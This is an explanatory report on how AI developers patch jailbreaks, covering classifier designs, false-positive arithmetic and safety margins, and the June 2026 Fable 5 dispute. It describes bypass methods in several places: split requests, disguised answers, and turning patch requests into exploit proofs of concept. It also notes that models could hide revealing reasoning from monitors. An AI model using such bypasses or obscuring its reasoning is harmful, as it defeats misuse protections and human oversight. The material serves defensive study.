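Later systems are designed to learn continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for prompts unlike its training data and needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. When Ming and colleagues tested this method, it never reacted to two new kinds of harmful content in ordinary wording, because nothing about them looked unusual. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that collects new jailbreak prompts from the internet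 and extracts techniques from research papers, which could help a developer prepare for these prompts and techniques before an attacker uses them on its product.

Attackers also learn from each patch. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two automated attacks, which revised their prompts after each failure, defeated both static defences in its test. A defence that learns from attempted attacks could keep up better, but attackers might feed it misleading examples. Partly for this reason, Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat.

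Even a fast patch comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests first, because the developer then has time to notice.

### Which layer to change

The Sangfor safeguard consists only of a classifier, so a patch can change only that layer. The developer of a hosted model can change several layers, and changing each one has different drawbacks.

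In further safety training, the developer pairs variants of the jailbreak with refusals and harmless requests in the same form with helpful answers, then adjusts the main model's parameters to make these responses more likely. The fix adds almost no computation per request and remains in every copy of the new version. But the developer has to test the whole model again, because the same parameters affect everything else it does. Ming and colleagues point out that this training is expensive to repeat and provides no second line of defence once an attacker gets past it.

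Input and output classifiers leave the main model unchanged, so a developer can retrain them quickly and restore the old version if something goes wrong. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model uses any computing power on it, but has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would be harmful. An output classifier can examine the answer itself, but has to do so while the model is still writing, because most products show users the text as it appears and cannot take it back.

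A classifier can also read the main model's activations. A small separate classifier may be unable to decode an encoded request, but the main model has to decode it to answer, and this may leave a recognisable pattern in its activations. Reading them adds very little computation because the main model produces them anyway, but the classifier works with only one model, so each new model needs its own.

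Some developers could also use a second model to monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and to stop the answer if the reasoning showed that it would be harmful. Barton-Cooper's results suggest that this would work better on some models than on others. Kimi K3 usually identified his template as a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning, which would give a monitor a clear signal. The Gemini 2.5 models seemed to accept the template, so a monitor would have to recognise the harmful content itself.

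This kind of monitoring can't help when reasoning is off, and the written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer. Training the main model on the monitor's verdicts would also be risky, because the model might learn to write less revealing reasoning and still give the harmful answer.

A developer can restrict some capabilities to people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and exploit development on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to known users, even though security professionals do both every day. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to models with more permissive safeguards. Restricting access helps when a defender and an attacker could send the same request, since no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. It doesn't protect against a stolen account or a dishonest customer.

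### Constitutional Classifiers and Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine these layers. They are based on a "constitution", a set of written rules that covers both permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues trained the first version on requests and answers that a model without safety training wrote for every category in the rules. They translated and reworded these, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and added a large set of ordinary harmless text. They could cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules and generating new data. One classifier checked the request, and another checked the answer after every token.

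In automated tests on jailbreaks left out of training, the complete system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an additional 0.38% of real requests.

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around the safeguards. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request. Both methods worked because one classifier saw only the request and the other only the answer. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request. This guards against a whole class of techniques, but it increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half.

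They reduced the cost by adding a cheaper check in front. The cheap check reads everything and sends suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. It can be wrong quite often, because it doesn't block anything itself. If $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one and $f$ the share of traffic sent on, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In their first two-stage design, the first-stage check used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total, so reducing its compute further was the best way to save more.

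Constitutional Classifiers++, the final version from January 2026, uses a linear probe for the first stage. A probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. With $\psi_t$ for the activations at token $t$, $W$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, its estimate that the exchange is harmful is

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

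where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

Training the probe was difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless sentences even if only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens at which the probe's estimate of harm was highest. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

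The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a compute figure of about 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier design's 0.43. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. In tests, the two together did better than either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes.

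| System | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a classifier runs on real traffic but its results don't affect what users see. Such a test needs a lot of traffic. Among 10,000 harmless requests, a classifier with a 0.05% error rate would block about five and one with a 0.1% rate about ten, and chance could hide that difference.

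Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final system with the first version, published in 2025. The extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction in computation is well supported, but the new design contributed less to the drop in refusals than these figures suggest. When Cunningham and colleagues built a system on the old design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%. Better training data, different settings or different traffic may explain most of the drop. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, so Anthropic gave up a little accuracy on harmless requests in return for much less computation and, judging by the red-teaming results, somewhat better protection.

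A weakness of the two-stage design is that the second stage never receives a jailbreak that the first stage misses. If each stage catches 99% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, together they catch only about 98%.

### Screening requests with small draft models

An input classifier has to predict the main model's answer from the request alone. In May 2026, Cai and colleagues proposed a safeguard with more evidence to work from, because a very small model first writes draft answers to the request.

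Using many draft answers makes it possible to detect a jailbreak fairly reliably even when it transfers unreliably to the small model. With 20 drafts and a limit of 15%, the safeguard blocks a request if a safety classifier flags at least four drafts. If a jailbreak got an unsafe draft from the small model 30% of the time, and the drafts were independent, at least four of the 20 would be unsafe 89% of the time. A harmless request with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer in each draft would reach four about 0.004% of the time.

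Screening with the draft method took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds. Waiting for the large model's full answer and then checking it took much longer. For one type of attack on Llama 3, it took 101.6 seconds instead of less than one. The draft method also let through 17% fewer jailbreaks than the check on the full answer, averaged over all combinations of attack and model, but the results varied so much between combinations that the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

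The safeguard's 98% accuracy on harmless requests means that it blocked about 2% of them, 40 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused. The two tests used different requests, but blocking 2% of harmless requests would still hardly be practical for a service with many users.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

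| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | about 1,000 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 998,900 |

The share of blocked requests that are harmful is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 1{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

About ten of every eleven requests that a safeguard blocks are false positives, meaning they are harmless. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false positives.

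The same calculation helps a developer judge a patch. If a patch raised the share of harmful requests caught from 99% to 99.9% but doubled the error rate on harmless ones, then in every million requests it would stop about one more harmful request and block about 1,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the harmful request was for help making a biological weapon, but not if it was for a rude poem.

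False positives also affect some users more than others. If they occurred at random, a user who sent 1,000 requests a month would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong refusal that month. In practice, a toxicologist may get wrong refusals every day, while a novelist may never get one. The average false-positive rate across all traffic can therefore be very low even when the product is nearly useless to one profession.

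Developers can reduce the problem by monitoring an account's whole history. In the example, an account with one blocked request has only a 9% chance of being harmful, which is poor grounds for a ban. A second block would raise the chance to about 99% if every account sent only harmful or only harmless requests and the classifier's errors were independent. But the errors aren't independent, because the toxicologist's second question resembles the first, so someone should read the conversations before closing an account.

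### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, the margin includes many tasks that mainly help defenders, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

The reasoning behind a margin is easiest to see as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $L$ the cost of allowing a harmful request and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

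$$pL > (1-p)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

If allowing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. It would then block even a request that was 99.9% certain to be harmless. The ratio is hard to choose because nobody can measure the harm from an attack that hasn't happened, and the users whose harmless requests are blocked don't make the choice.

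A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for how harmful they look, and a jailbreak lowers the score of a harmful request from 85 to 55. A classifier that blocks everything above 60 would let the request through, while one that blocks everything above 40 would stop it. But the second classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60. Many reported jailbreaks only get such harmless requests past the classifier, and Anthropic considers them minor.

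Developers can reduce a safety margin later. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

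Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate and doesn't say whether the classifier resists jailbreaks as well as before. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their work. The patch for the jailbreak that Amazon reported, by contrast, interrupted more ordinary programming, though it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

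### Where a patch does not reach

The layer that a developer changes also determines which copies of a model the patch can protect.

| Repair | Older versions on the developer's servers | Copies that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Further safety training | Only if the developer retrains or replaces them | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes, if the developer adds them there too | Only if the person running the copy uses them |
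| Classifier on activations | Only after training one for each version | Only if someone trains one and the person running the copy uses it |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Yes, for versions that write out their reasoning | Only if the person running the copy uses it |
| Restricted access | Yes | No |

Developers often keep older versions of a model available because business customers have built products on them. An attacker may be able to avoid a patch that exists only in the newest version by choosing an older one. The older model is usually less capable, which limits the harm, but a developer that has fixed a jailbreak in its newest model should still test that jailbreak on every version customers can use. It should also test the jailbreak on any model that answers in place of a blocked one, as Opus 5 does for Fable 5's biology questions.

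Open-weight models are harder to patch. Cai and colleagues describe an attacker who has the parameters and can run the model, change any part of it and train it further. They suggest that classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs would still protect it. That holds if a company runs the open model as a service and the attacker is only a customer. An attacker who runs their own copy can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. A safer new release helps people who switch to it but does not change copies people already have.

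A patch also doesn't protect other developers' models that have the same weakness. Those developers have to learn of the jailbreak and patch their own models.

Old jailbreaks may also work again when a developer trains a new model. The new model may not have been trained on the examples used to train the last one to refuse, and an activation classifier built for the old model won't work on it. Developers can guard against this by keeping every confirmed jailbreak and its variants in a permanent test set, as Sangfor does when it checks each new version against earlier threats.

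Public tests show more clearly that some jailbreaks never went away than that others returned after a patch. Barton-Cooper's template worked about as well on DeepSeek's newest model as on its older ones, which suggests that nobody had fixed it in between. To show that a jailbreak had returned, a tester would need to see it work on one version, fail after a patch and work again on a later version. Outsiders seldom have all three results, because the version from before the patch may no longer be available. A developer that keeps the old versions could run all three tests and publish the success rates without revealing the prompts.

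## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for almost three weeks. Developers usually check, grade and fix jailbreaks in private. Two members of the US cabinet were paying attention to this one within three days of the model's release, while the people involved still disagreed about how serious it was.

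### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a model this capable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

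Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Its researchers tested Fable 5 that week and got past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios.

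On Friday, 12 June, the government asked Anthropic to take the models down. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 pm.

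Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Two accounts of 12 June

Neither side disputes that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, or that Anthropic kept the models online until Lutnick's letter arrived. They disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, what the government told Anthropic, and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

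David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case the following day, in a post quoted and summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government.

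Unnamed officials said much the same. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access, instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

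In its statement that evening, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The letter had not explained the national security concern in any detail. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Although Anthropic complained about verbal evidence, it said in the same statement that it had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis of the directive. It therefore knew what the technique was by Friday evening, even if the government had not supplied the report. Nobody has established how long it had known. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

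The two sides disagree about when their talks began. An Anthropic source said the demand came in a call at 1 pm on Friday, while an official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources put the effort at nearly 24 hours.

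Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused and Anthropic's denial may both be partly true. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90-minute deadline, since even Sangfor's automated system needs about 16 hours. Anthropic might have managed a crude filter, but the only dependable way to meet the deadline was to take the model offline, and it chose not to. An official could reasonably call that choice a refusal even if Anthropic had never turned down a repair, as it could reasonably say.

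Amazon has said very little. At the time, a spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. This would fit a Politico report, also relayed by Financial Express, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought the subject up himself. Amy Herzog, head of security at Amazon's cloud division, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had helped improve Fable 5's protections and that the result gave adversaries no significant new capabilities. She did not mention the original report or say how serious she thought the jailbreak had been.

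### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to her description, which Willison quotes, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to look for the security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked for ordinary programming help with the same code, they got patches. They then manually turned this output, in several steps, into scripts that test the patches.

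People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). A proof of concept is a short program that shows a vulnerability is real. Security teams use one to confirm that a patch works, and an attacker can use the same program as the start of an exploit.

Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. She is not neutral, since Anthropic chose her as a reader and she signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But she had read the report, and her description of it is hard to reconcile with officials' claim in Fox Business that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Willison adds that a coding model has to repair security flaws because they are the most important kind of bug. The counterargument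 is that a patch also shows where the flaw is, so an attacker could ask for repairs to somebody else's code to learn how to break into it.

Part of the disagreement is over how to judge severity. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced so far. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. If the danger comes from the model behind the safeguards, even a small weakness in them is alarming. Testers may stop once they have proved their point, and a skilled team may then take the same technique further, as the UK AI Security Institute did within days with its own jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic answers that the jailbreak reached only into its safety margin and that the classifiers still stop clearly harmful requests. Testing the technique on more dangerous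 tasks could show which side is right in this case.

### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. In its post of 30 June, it said that many of these models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its own models in the test.

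If other models could reliably do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help with those tasks. Anthropic also said that other public models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass, so an attacker would have had no reason to spend time jailbreaking Fable 5 to find them.

A task that every model can do gives no information about what happens on harder tasks. In the hypothetical cases below, only a model like Mythos could find the hard flaw.

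| Task | Fable 5 with the jailbreak | Best other model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw, like those in the report | Finds it | Finds it | None |
| Hard flaw, if the technique still gets past the classifiers | Finds it | Fails | Large |
| Hard flaw, if the classifiers stop the technique | Gives no answer | Fails | None |

Anthropic's published comparison covers only easy vulnerabilities. The results support Anthropic's statement that the report exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and they are good evidence that Amazon had demonstrated very little. But they don't show that the technique was harmless against other targets, because they would have been the same whether or not it also worked on hard vulnerabilities. Testing that would require using the technique, with the original classifiers running, on vulnerabilities that no weaker model could find. Anthropic has not published such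 a test.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many tries each model needed or whether its staff gave the models hints, so "could" may mean that a model succeeded once in 50 tries.

The company ran this comparison on its own product while trying to get the controls lifted, so it had a strong interest in this result. Only someone with the report can repeat the test, and Amazon and the government both had it. Two of the eight models were OpenAI's and one was Moonshot AI's. Amazon and the government could query those models themselves, which made the claim easier to check, and neither has publicly contradicted the result.

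### The new classifier

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier for the behaviour in the report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on, and it gives no rate for altered versions of the technique. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, patches worked less well on altered versions than on the original.

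Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, according to Anthropic, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment after the patch might get much the same help from the older model. The patch would reduce the danger only if the technique also worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and the published tests don't show whether it does.

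Anthropic acknowledged that after the patch the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. On 2 July, Moussouris published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the patch inconvenienced programmers for little gain in security. Anthropic says it made the patch "even so", and it may have had to do so to end the dispute.

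Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The tests were a check from outside the company, but the quoted words are Anthropic's, and it gives no success rates from CAISI's tests. Praise for the old safeguards also fits poorly with the directive, because those safeguards were in place on 12 June. They could have been strong in general and still have had one serious weakness, but the quoted phrase doesn't suggest that CAISI thought so.

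### Other reasons for the controls

The jailbreak cannot fully explain the government's action, because the controls also covered Mythos 5, which was designed to have fewer safeguards than Fable 5. A way past Fable 5's safeguards gave the government no new reason to restrict Mythos 5.

Officials had already been worried about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request.

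Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from inside China. The suspicion fits the legal basis of Lutnick's letter, which relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

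Some observers suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. The timing alone doesn't prove a connection, because the Amazon report and the concerns about Mythos would also explain why the government acted when it did.

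Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the letter before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said they did not need to. In S&P Global's (2026) account, he did not say whether anyone in the government had reproduced the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter.

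The directive's legal basis may not survive a challenge. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring such use under export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

### What has been set up since

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS argued that the episode had shown the harm in having no standing process for jailbreak reports. The government had imposed an unprecedented control while the jailbreak's severity was still unresolved. CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and grade such reports so that the response could match the risk. It also proposed monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

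Such a process might have settled much of this dispute quickly. Anthropic had already compared the reported behaviour with GPT-5.5's by the evening of 12 June, so a government laboratory with the report and access to the models could probably have done the same within a day or two. It could then have tried the technique on harder targets. If officials feared that attackers would use the jailbreak in the meantime, they could have asked for a restriction with an end date. CNAS accepts that officials would still have to make the decision themselves.

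Anthropic's own commitments are the most specific new arrangements. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff work alongside the testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide new safeguards for independent testing, and it has set aside computing power for government research. According to DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also opened its HackerOne programme and drafted the severity scale that preceded the Frontier Model Forum's.

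On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers can share a model with officials up to 30 days before its release. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the administration had described Fable 5 to Anthropic as the first test of the order. Mayer Brown reports that by 26 June another developer, which it does not name, was limiting the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

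In July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks reports of software vulnerabilities and decides which to repair first. Moussouris says it covers open-source software and critical infrastructure. It could help defenders fix flaws that a jailbroken model finds, but CNAS's proposal centred on reproducing and grading the jailbreak itself.

The framework is voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order. He expected the government to write more rules for releases of advanced models. When a Republican member suggested that Congress look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.
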